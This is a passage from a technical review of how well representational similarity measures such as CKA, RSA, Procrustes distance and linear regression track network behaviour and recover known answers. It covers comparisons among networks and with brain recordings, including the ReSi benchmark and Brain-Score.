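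They could also choose the scores in advance. They took a trained network with 85.9 per cent accuracy and trained it further to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen table of CKA scores between its layers. The first and last layers of such a network normally score low against each other, but after the extra training they scored high, and accuracy was 85.4 per cent. Raising the scores between all the layers left accuracy at 85.5 per cent, and lowering them all left it at 85.4. They also made the table of scores look like a carrot and a Christmas tree, with accuracy never below 85.3 per cent. In one of the altered networks, a group of images from a single class had moved far from the rest in one direction, although the training goals did not specify such a shift.

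### Do trained networks show the same gap?

A defender of CKA can reply that these manipulations need not resemble the differences between real networks, an objection that also applies to the random tables that Cloos and colleagues optimized. Ordinary training may never push one class thousands of units away from the others. Davari and colleagues titled a workshop version of their work *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, but in the full paper they concede that some of the troublesome changes may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as with many downloaded pretrained models.

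Some of these changes do arise without anyone planning them. Davari and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues, who found large blocks of similar layers in very wide and very deep networks and in 2022 traced the high CKA scores in these blocks to a few dominant images. A few outliers can therefore determine the score in a normally trained network.

A fuller test of the reply needs many normally trained networks whose function is known. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. The networks varied in architecture, nonlinearity, size, penalty on large weights and random seed. The first task was to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. The second was to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency,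 and the third was to add up one noisy input while ignoring another.

The team compared the networks' activity using SVCCA, which grouped them by architecture and nonlinearity. CKA gave similar groupings. The team also compared the networks' fixed points, which are states where a network's activity stays the same while its input is constant. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, and unstable ones between them that steered activity from one memory to another. The team drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with links showing where activity went when they nudged it away from each point. These graphs were very similar across architectures, so by this account the networks shared a method for solving the task, although their geometry differed.

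A graph of fixed points describes a network much more coarsely than a cloud of responses does, so we should expect graphs to agree more. The team also discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than a tenth of the total. In the third task, the fixed points still differed by nonlinearity, and the more complex architectures spread the running total over more dimensions. The result for untrained networks, which cannot do the task at all, is harder to explain away. On the third task, the average canonical correlation between a trained and an untrained network could be higher than between two trained networks with different nonlinearities.

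### Simple features take up more of the geometry

This is partly because a component's size depends on how a network learned a feature as well as on whether the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave small networks 32 binary inputs and trained them to report two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. Each feature had its own output, so both mattered equally to the task, and the networks learned both perfectly.

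In the layer before the output, the easy feature nevertheless explained far more of the variance. The first two principal components of one network separated the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature alone. Keeping only those two components was enough for the network to classify the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

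The network used the hard feature even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference in activity between inputs with and without the feature, and added it to or subtracted it from the layer's activity. This reversed the network's outputs for the hard feature without changing its outputs for the easy one. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because its two values were closer together in the layer's activity.

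Networks usually learn easy features first, so the team trained some networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can encode a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether a sum is odd or even through various intermediate steps. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) notes that all the natural ways to represent a linear feature, by contrast, are equivalent up to a linear transformation. The gap disappeared when the team counted all the variance related to the four hard inputs in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

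A feature's frequency also affected how much variance it explained. A feature present in 10 per cent of the training examples explained less than an equally difficult one present in half of them, even though the networks output both perfectly.

This bias can distort RSA results. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared the networks using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. Two networks that both computed a pair of odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

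The reply to Davari and colleagues therefore holds for some of their manipulations but not as a general defence, because ordinary training can also produce networks that compute the same thing but score as dissimilar. The frequency of this in large models is hard to estimate, because the clearest demonstrations use small networks and artificial tasks. The bias also has no simple correction, because its direction can vary. Lampinen and colleagues found that one family of image networks, ResNets, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour in one experiment, although the networks had learned colour first. Networks trained with one common optimizer and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) ended up slightly favouring hard features.

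### Which measures follow behaviour most closely?

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt made the first systematic attempt to rank similarity measures by how well they track networks' behaviour. They reasoned that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They mainly studied copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained from different random seeds.

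Two preliminary tests revealed opposite weaknesses in PWCCA and CKA. PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA was not sensitive enough to lost information. The team deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the CKA distance between the damaged copy and the original exceeded the distance between two models with different seeds. Before the deletions, a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

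| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into a benchmark. They used the best-performing representation in a set as a reference and measured how far every other representation was from it and how much worse each one performed. A similarity measure's score was the rank correlation between these distances and the gaps in performance. Some tests measured performance with probes, and others used accuracy on a type of input that the model had not been trained on.

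| What varied between the models | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
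| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was never far behind the best measure, while CKA and PWCCA each did well on some tests and poorly on others. The test that deletes components is open to the same objection as Davari and colleagues' shifts, since training does not delete components. It also favours measures that are sensitive to small components. The other tests compare unaltered models, and the three measures perform more similarly on them.

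Bo and colleagues tested more measures on a more varied set of models. Their 19 vision models included convolutional networks, transformers and some untrained networks with random weights. For each of 20 image datasets, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activity, usually from the layer before the output. The datasets ranged from stylized versions of familiar photographs to new tasks with faces and flowers. They then compared the answers of every pair of models in several ways, such as checking whether both made mistakes on the same images. Finally, they correlated these behavioural similarities with the similarities from each representational measure.

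| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The three measures that compare the overall shape of a representation did better than the two that allow flexible linear mappings. Bo and colleagues attribute linear predictivity's poor result to its flexibility. A trained network can predict the activity of an untrained one well, so the score stays high even though the two networks behave very differently.

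The untrained networks probably account for much of this ranking. The team measured how well each score separated trained from untrained models using d′, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their spread. Procrustes had a d′ of 3.73, linear predictivity 0.55 and CCA 0.57. Behaviour also clearly separated trained from untrained models, but it hardly distinguished convolutional networks from transformers. A measure could therefore correlate well with behaviour mainly by detecting which networks had been trained. The study supports using Procrustes or CKA to detect large differences in function, but it provides less evidence on how to rank several good models. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at coarse distinctions and that reading out behaviour differently, such as from only a few units, could change the results.

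### The ReSi benchmark and the results from 2026

*ReSi* tests finer distinctions, using 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with behaviour. They use ten models that differ only in their random seeds, and check whether pairs with lower similarity scores differ more in accuracy or in the probabilities they give to each answer.

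The other four tests check whether a measure can recover a difference the team built in. Three use groups of models trained with random labels, misleading shortcuts in the data, or different amounts of data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples). The fourth checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower scores.

No measure did best on every test. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph models. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision models. It is closely related to mutual nearest neighbours, and divides the number of neighbours two systems share by the number that appear in either system's list. Few earlier studies had used it to compare networks.

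The table below gives the correlations from the two behavioural tests for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image network, on photographs from 100 classes. A positive correlation means models with more similar representations behaved more alike.

| Measure | BERT, accuracy | BERT, outputs | ResNet18, accuracy | ResNet18, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
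| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.36 |

These correlations are much lower than those in Bo and colleagues' study. One reason is that models differing only in their seeds behave almost alike, which leaves little variation to explain. Accuracy is also a crude target, because two models can both score 90 per cent while making mistakes on different inputs. For BERT, most of the measures in the table predicted differences in outputs better than differences in accuracy. Ten models also give only 45 pairs, which are not independent, so small gaps between measures mean little.

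Nearly all of these comparisons use a single layer, although a network's behaviour depends on all its layers. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combine several layers before comparing networks. They turn each layer's table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk between stimuli, in which steps between similar stimuli are more likely. Multiplying the probability tables from several layers keeps the relations between stimuli that those layers share. They then compare the two networks' products using a version of CKA or of distance correlation, a related measure.

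Combining layers improved on the 24 older measures in several of ReSi's behavioural tests. For accuracy differences between BERT models, the multi-layer version of CKA reached 0.43, compared with 0.35 for the best older measure. For the outputs of SmolLM2, a larger language model, the multi-layer version of distance correlation reached 0.74, up from 0.57. However, it did worse than several older measures on BERT's outputs, and results on graphs were mixed. On ResNet101, a deeper image network, no measure exceeded 0.18 for accuracy. Khandait and Gerken used layers spread through the network for accuracy and layers close to the output for individual answers, so a researcher with a new kind of model would not know in advance which layers to combine.

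### Why equal outputs can hide a difference

Two networks can give the same answer to every test input for different reasons. Suppose that in a set of photographs every dog faces left and every truck faces right. One network might tell them apart by shape and another by direction, and both would be right every time. The networks would disagree on a photograph of a dog facing right. If each network represented only the feature it used, their internal responses to the original photographs could be identical, and every similarity measure would give a perfect score.

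Something similar happens in language models. The misleading sentence pairs in Ding and colleagues' benchmark come from HANS, a dataset that tests whether a model relies on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the two sentences contain the same words. One hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned from the same starting model with different seeds, performed similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on these misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent.

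Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores from ordinary sentences only, yet the scores still correlated with accuracy on the misleading ones, at 0.46 to 0.57. The internal activity therefore partly revealed a difference that ordinary test accuracy had missed. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the random seed, the subject of the earlier complaint, also reflected real differences in behaviour.

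The warning is unreliable. The correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.24 when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, and they were about 0.05 for 100 image networks tested on corrupted photographs. Ding and colleagues offered these language and image tests as a challenge for future measures. Khandait and Gerken's multi-layer CKA raised the best correlation on the two language tests from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numerical reasoning, but even 0.41 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

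Differences that don't affect a network's present answers can also affect what another system learns from it. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activity of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. In the new training data, the two features predicted the right answer equally well. They then tested the classifiers on inputs where only one feature did. When both features had been highly reliable in training, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

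Even identical representations do not settle what a network will learn next. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves this for a network's output layer. When a training example updates that layer, the change to each weight is proportional to an incoming activation multiplied by an error at the output. If a and a′ are the activations for two examples, and e and e′ are the errors, the overlap between their updates is

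(a · a′)(e · e′)

Two tasks can produce identical activations but errors at different outputs. Because the errors don't overlap, training on one task does not move the output layer in a direction that helps with the other. CKA, RSA and SVCCA use only the activations, so they cannot distinguish this case from one in which the errors also match.

Sweeney tested whether activation similarity could identify which source data would best prepare a language model for a target task. When Sweeney kept the prompts fixed and changed only the word that stood for each label, activation similarity picked the best source 20 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A method that also used the errors picked it 66.7 per cent of the time. Activation similarity was competitive when the tasks came from naturally different kinds of text.

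## Which measures recover an answer that is known in advance?

Another way to test a measure is to build a case where researchers already know the right answer and check whether the measure finds it. For example, if someone trains two copies of a network from different random weights, the third layer of one copy should resemble the third layer of the other more than the eighth. *ReSi* calls this "grounding by design". The test only checks whether matching pairs score higher than mismatched ones, so nobody has to say what a score of 0.7 means. But researchers need a good reason to believe that the matching pairs really are more similar.

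### Matching layers across training runs

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used a test of this kind to argue for CKA. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on small photographs. For each layer in one copy, they found the layer in another copy with the highest similarity score, and counted how often it was the corresponding layer. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

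| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

CKA's success depends on its denominator. Without it, a layer with large responses can score highly against every other layer.

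The low scores for CCA and regression are a good reason to avoid CCA on very wide layers, but they don't show that flexible mappings fail in general. Convolutional layers can have more units than there are images, and a measure that ignores all linear mixing can't tell such layers apart. Kornblith and colleagues also scored the regression on the data used to fit it, so overfitting could explain its failures. When they repeated the test on transformers, whose layers were all the same width, every measure did much better than chance, and CCA with squared correlations was among the best.

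### Replacing the brain with a known network

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, applied the same idea to comparisons with the brain. They first used regression to score 15 image networks with very different designs against macaque recordings. In V2, V4 and IT, the standard deviation of the networks' scores was below 0.03, so either the designs were equally good models of these areas or the method could not tell them apart.

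To test which measures recover a known answer, Han and colleagues replaced the macaque recordings with activity from a network whose architecture they knew. The candidates were six networks, including convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. Each served in turn as the target, and one candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually trained from a different random seed. The team sampled 3,000 units from each target layer and used 3,200 images of synthetic objects, as Brain-Score does. The activity contained no noise, so the task was easier than it would be with a real brain.

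Regression, tested on held-out images, gave the highest median score to the correct architecture for most target layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of three networks. For some layers of ResNet18, the best match was CORnet-S. A researcher who trusted that result would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

CKA ranked the correct architecture first in the cases tested, although some incorrect architectures scored nearly as high. The margins were larger when the comparison included every unit in the target layer, which is possible with artificial networks but not with electrode recordings.

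Han and colleagues also removed the exact match from the candidates and tested whether the scores could at least show if a target used convolution or attention, which lets a network combine information from distant parts of an image. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three new targets. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. CKA showed no significant difference between the groups for 15 target layers, and regression showed none for 10. Regression was therefore slightly better at identifying the family, although CKA had been better at identifying the exact architecture. The family test is closer to the problem of comparing models with brains, because nobody expects a model to match the brain in every detail.

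Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. That is about the best score a model of the brain could be expected to get, even though nobody thinks AlexNet is a copy of the visual cortex.

### Recovering the model behind human judgements

Real data also contain noise, which Han and colleagues left out. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) included it by simulating human behaviour. It used a dataset in which people looked at three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. With 1,854 photographs and 4.5 million judgements, the dataset is far larger than those from most experiments of this kind.

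They took the final layer of each of 20 vision networks and multiplied its responses by a fitted matrix of weights, W. The inner products of the transformed responses gave a similarity S for every pair of photographs. The probability of choosing photograph a as the odd one out was then

p(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / ( exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T) )

The more alike b and c are, the more likely the model is to pick a. T controls how variable the choices are. Avitan and Golan set T so that simulated answers were as inconsistent as those of people, who individually agreed with the majority only 67.8 per cent of the time.

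The test had four steps:

1. Fit all 20 networks to the human judgements.
2. Choose one fitted network and use it to generate artificial judgements.
3. Fit all 20 networks from scratch to the artificial judgements, and test their predictions on new photographs.
4. Count a success if the network that generated the judgements predicts them best.

The study ran 600 simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes. Guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time. The success rate stayed below 20 per cent with a few thousand judgements and below 50 per cent with 100,000. Even with 4.2 million, it did not reach 80 per cent.

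Networks with more units have more weights to fit, but this did not explain the errors, because reducing every network to 500 principal components did not improve recovery. Trying to identify only broader properties of the true network did not help much either. In an expanded set of 30 networks, the best predictor had the same type of training as the true network only 73.7 per cent of the time.

The errors were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, was often identified as the source of data that another network had generated. Networks were harder to recover if fitting them to human judgements had greatly changed the distances between their representations of the photographs. A likely reason is that the whole change has to be relearned from limited, noisy data, while the penalty on W discourages large changes. A competing network that already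 resembles human judgements needs a smaller change.

Avitan and Golan then restricted the matrix W to different degrees. The most restricted version used each network's responses unchanged, the next rescaled each unit separately, and a third allowed ten weighted sums of units. More flexibility improved predictions of human judgements but made the true network harder to identify. With a full matrix, several networks predicted the human data almost as well as the noise allowed, and none was significantly better than all the rest. The study used choices among three photographs, and Avitan and Golan warn that the problem could be more or less severe with neural recordings, which have many continuous responses per image.

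### Separating families of models and regions of the brain

In *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025; revised and expanded in 2026), Wu, Saha and colleagues compared how well several measures separate known groups of models. They took 35 vision models trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and sorted them into six families by architecture and training method. Two of the families, ConvNeXt and Swin, mix features of convolutional networks and transformers. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to pairs within a family than to pairs from different families. They measured this separation with d′, as Bo and colleagues had done for trained and untrained networks.

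| Measure | Separation of model families (d′) |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the three measures that fit a mapping from one system to the other, separation fell as the mapping became more flexible, from soft matching to Procrustes to linear predictivity. The pattern was similar on three other image datasets.

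The known groups for the brain were regions of visual cortex. Wu and colleagues used fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs from 10 visual regions in 4 people. One person's V1 should resemble another person's V1 more than another person's V4. They compared regions only across people, because fMRI blurs neighbouring regions of the same brain together. They also left out SVCCA and PWCCA, whose scores were inflated because voxels greatly outnumbered images. RSA, CKA and soft matching again separated the groups better than linear predictivity did. Some of CKA's separation could come from region size, since its null baseline is higher for regions with more voxels, but Pearson-based RSA largely avoids this problem and also separated the groups well.

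No single measure separated every pair of groups well, so Wu and colleagues combined them using similarity network fusion, a method from genomics. Each measure first produces a network that links every model to the others, with stronger links between more similar models. The method then updates these networks over several rounds. To update the link between models A and B in the RSA network, for example, it finds the models closest to each in that network, then averages how similar the two sets of neighbors are according to the other measures. Links that several measures support grow stronger, while links that only one supports fade. After the last round, the method averages the networks into one.

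Fusion raised d′ to 12.42 for the model families and 21.45 for the brain regions. The value for the brain regions was nearly five times that of the best single measure. Averaging the measures gave much lower values than fusion.

These gains probably overstate how much information the measures add to one another. Averaging over neighbours makes the scores within each group more uniform, which raises d′ by itself. If two groups' average scores differ by 0.4 and the spread is 0.1, d′ is 4. Cutting the spread to a third raises d′ to 12 with the same averages. The plain average does not involve this smoothing, so it is not a fair control. A better control would apply the same smoothing to a single measure.

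### Does separating architectures show anything about computation?

A measure can separate two families of networks because they compute different things, or because the measure responds to details that don't affect the computation. Suppose a convolutional network and a transformer recognise dogs using the same features, but the transformer represents some of those features more strongly. RSA may separate the two networks, and the test would count this as a success, even though the result would mislead someone who wants to know whether the networks work in the same way.

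In 2025 Wu and colleagues said that a good measure should identify shared mechanisms and distinguish different ones. But they knew only how each model was built and trained, not which mechanisms it used. The 2026 paper more accurately describes the test as recovering "procedural" differences between models. It also leaves open why linear predictivity separates the model families poorly. The measure may be too permissive, or the families may contain much of the same information.

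Other work shows that the problem occurs in practice. In the recurrent networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained, SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture even though the graphs of their fixed points suggested a shared method. *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons* (Grant, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) analysed simple networks that had all learned the same function. They could look similar or different under RSA, depending on the size of their random starting weights. Wide networks trained on two different tasks also looked similar if their starting weights were large, because such networks barely change their internal representations during training.

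Flexible measures have this weakness too. One example is the Brain-Score for inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes from a fitted prediction of neural responses. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) raised or lowered this score by changing a network's weights while keeping its function fixed. The score changed within a single network by at least as much as the whole gap between architectures.

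The clusters that Wu and colleagues found after fusion raise the same difficulty. Self-supervised convolutional networks, which learned without labels, grouped more closely with self-supervised transformers than with supervised convolutional networks. The training method may have led to shared computational strategies, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but their test had counted the two self-supervised groups as separate families. Deciding whether the cluster reflects a real similarity or an error in the measure would require evidence from outside the similarity scores, such as whether the models make the same mistakes.

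The objection has less force for brain regions. Neuroscientists have independent evidence that V1 and higher visual areas respond to different features, so a measure that cannot separate them across people misses an important difference.

### What flexible measures lose and gain

Flexible measures do badly on many of these tests because fitting raises the scores of wrong candidates as well as the right one. A regression can reweight the features two systems share, which removes many of the differences that would distinguish them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, measured this effect in simulated brain scans. They generated the responses from one set of features and built a rival set by replacing one of the features that mattered. They then compared ordinary RSA with a version that first fitted weights from the features to each voxel.

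| | RSA without fitting | RSA after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| True model's score | 0.367 | 0.616 |
| Rival's score | 0.333 | 0.585 |
| Difference | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Fitting the weights made both models match the held-out data far better but did not widen the gap between them. With more noise, fitting lowered the rate at which RSA chose the true model from 75.0 to 72.2 per cent, or from 72.8 to 67.6 per cent when the noise was correlated between nearby voxels.

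However, strict measures do not always score best. In *ReSi*, the groups share an architecture and differ in their training data. The table shows how well five measures separated such groups for ResNet18, with 1 as a perfect score.

| What differed in training | One-to-one matching of units | Procrustes | Linear CKA | RSA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of random labels | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
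| Reliability of a shortcut | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Amount of augmentation | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Here regression did better than one-to-one matching on every test, possibly because the individual units of the last layer vary with the random seed, which makes the effect of the training data harder to detect by pairing units. For BERT, none of the five measures scored above 0.61 on any of the three tests.

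Gao and colleagues found that the most accurate measure also depends on how the responses arise. When they generated a single response, such as a reaction time, as a weighted sum of features, regression identified the true model 94.2 per cent of the time, RSA with Pearson correlation 91.6 per cent and RSA with Spearman correlation 85.3 per cent. When they instead generated the response from the correlation distances between stimuli, using an S-shaped curve, RSA based on correlation distance identified the true model 99.0 per cent of the time, regression 95.9 per cent and RSA based on Euclidean distance 83.4 per cent. A measure did best when its assumptions matched the process that produced the data, which nobody knows in advance for a real brain.

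Flexible measures are worse at identifying the right model, but they allow for differences between individual brains and can predict responses to new stimuli, which is what drew neuroscientists to regression. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that accurate prediction is valuable in itself for brain-computer interfaces, and that a model that reliably predicts a neural system can also be used to control it. For these purposes, it matters little whether a different network would have predicted the same neurons equally well. A possible compromise is to limit the mapping to what works between real animals.

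## Does the choice of measure change which models count as brain-like?

Brain-Score, which Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a widely used public ranking of vision models by how closely they match the brain. A model's place in such a ranking depends on both the similarity measure and how the benchmark combines scores from different experiments.

### How Brain-Score ranks models

Brain-Score's results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Some tests compare the model with recordings from V1, V2, V4 or IT. Others compare its behaviour with that of people or monkeys, for example by checking whether both misclassify the same images. A typical neural test has four steps:

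1. Run the model on the images that the experimenters showed to the monkeys.
2. Use some of the images to fit a regularized linear regression from the model's activity to the responses at each recording site.
3. Predict the responses to the remaining images.
4. Square the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, and adjust it for the noise ceiling.

A model's overall score is the average of its neural score and its behavioural score, and this average determines its rank.

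Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) found in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* that the overall score mostly reflects behaviour. Behavioural scores explained 95 per cent of its variance across models, and neural scores explained 33 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the two scores are correlated. If the figures are squared correlations, behavioural scores must vary nearly four times as much between models as neural scores do. The top two models on the leaderboard ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

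Ahlert and colleagues also tried two other ways of combining the tests. Rescaling every test to the same mean and spread before averaging gave a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the official one. Averaging each model's ranks instead gave a correlation of only 0.47. They call the changes arguably not "dramatic", but at 0.47 many models moved a long way in the ranking, even though their individual test scores were the same.

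Across 80 models with complete results on 69 metrics, the metrics correlated only weakly with one another. The average correlation between two metrics was 0.198, and some correlations were negative. Metrics of the same kind usually correlated more strongly, especially behavioural ones that used the same dataset. One metric, which compares the parts of an image that matter to a model with the parts that people attend to, had no significant correlation with any other. However, that analysis covered only 42 models and corrected strictly for the number of comparisons, so a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to count as significant.

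The average of 0.198 does not show how much the choice of similarity measure matters, because most of these metrics also use different data, and a model can match V1 well but IT badly. To isolate the effect of the measure, researchers have to apply different measures to the same models and recordings.

### Two measures on the same brain scans

Soni, Srivastava, Kording and Khosla stated their view in the title of a 2024 preprint, *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) cite the preprint in *Only Brains Align with Brains* as evidence that different measures rank models inconsistently.

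Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with the brain using two measures, RSA with correlation distances and linear predictivity with ridge regression. The brain data were fMRI scans of 19 visual regions in 10 people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The models included image classifiers, video models and CLIP, and 26 of them shared one architecture and one set of indoor scenes but had learned different tasks. For each model and region, the team chose the best layer on 1,000 videos and reported its score on another 102.

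V-JEPA 2, a family of video models trained without labels, scored highest overall on both measures. Several very different models scored nearly as high, including CLIP and a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes.

Höfling and colleagues then tested whether the top model was really ahead. They resampled the 10 people many times and recalculated the top model's average score each time. They counted any model whose average fell within the resulting 95 per cent interval as "effectively equivalent". Most regions had several such models. The method may overstate the number of ties, because differences between people that raise or lower every model's score together widen the interval. Comparing two models person by person would remove much of this variation.

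Such ties may arise partly because fitting makes models look alike. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared varied networks with human inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Trained networks explained 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, while fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by 124 per cent.

### Matching a brain as well as another brain does

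The two measures led to different conclusions about how good the best models were. Höfling and colleagues judged the models by a standard from *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Khosla co-wrote both that paper and the 2024 preprint. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its behaviour can pass for a person's. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires the machine's internal activity to resemble a brain's as closely as one brain resembles another.

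The researcher chooses a measure, computes the distance between every pair of individuals, and then computes the distance between the model and each individual. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances, and the model's distances are not systematically larger. The researcher also needs to correct the scores for noise.

Judged against the similarity between animals, some models are closer to the goal than the usual noise ceiling suggests. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* reports that models reach about 90 per cent of that similarity on a common set of macaque IT recordings and nearly as much in mouse visual cortex, but fall far short in the monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex.

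A pass means little if the experiment has few animals. With two monkeys and a symmetric measure, there is one distance between the monkeys and two between the model and a monkey. Even if both of the model's distances are larger, a permutation test over the three possible groupings cannot give a p-value below one third. The model therefore cannot fail the significance test, however poor it is, and the result depends entirely on whether its distances look systematically larger.

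Höfling and colleagues used scans from 10 people and compared 50 pairs. Under linear predictivity, the best models matched or exceeded the similarity between people in almost all regions, but under RSA they did not. A model could therefore pass the test with one measure and fail it with the other on the same scans. The paper that proposed the test accepts this, because the measures test for different kinds of resemblance.

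Regression probably makes the test easier to pass because it can reweight a model's features to suit each voxel. A model also has an advantage over another person as a predictor because its responses contain no scanner noise. Höfling and colleagues therefore calculated a second reference, in which the average of nine people's responses predicted the tenth person's. Averaging removes much of the noise, and this reference was substantially higher than the first. They suggest it may be a more meaningful target.

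### Patterns across brain regions

Höfling and colleagues also proposed a way to separate models that tie on one region. A good model of V1 should resemble V1 more than it resembles distant regions, and to about the same relative degree as another person's V1 does. They correlate a model's scores against every region, which they call its alignment pattern, with the corresponding scores for a brain.

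Suppose two models have the same score for V1:

| Compared with one person's | V1 | V2 | Face region | Correlation with brain pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.65 |

Model B is as good a match for V1 as model A, but it matches the face region even better, which V1 does not.

The patterns were consistent across people and differed between regions. For six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the anatomical connections between regions, measured in 1,065 other people, more than chance would predict. No model's pattern matched a brain's as well as other brains' patterns did, and the V-JEPA models did poorly in most regions. Far fewer candidates remained when the team required a model to be among the best on both its RSA score and its pattern, and the V-JEPA models were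 eliminated for most regions.

The pattern cannot replace the ordinary score, because correlation ignores the overall level and a model with low scores everywhere could still have the right pattern. The analysis also needs a similarity measure to produce the scores, and Höfling and colleagues used RSA for their main results. Under linear predictivity, the V-JEPA models matched V1 and higher areas about equally well. This might only mean that one layer contains both simple and complex features, which regression can pick out as needed.

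### Comparing decisions

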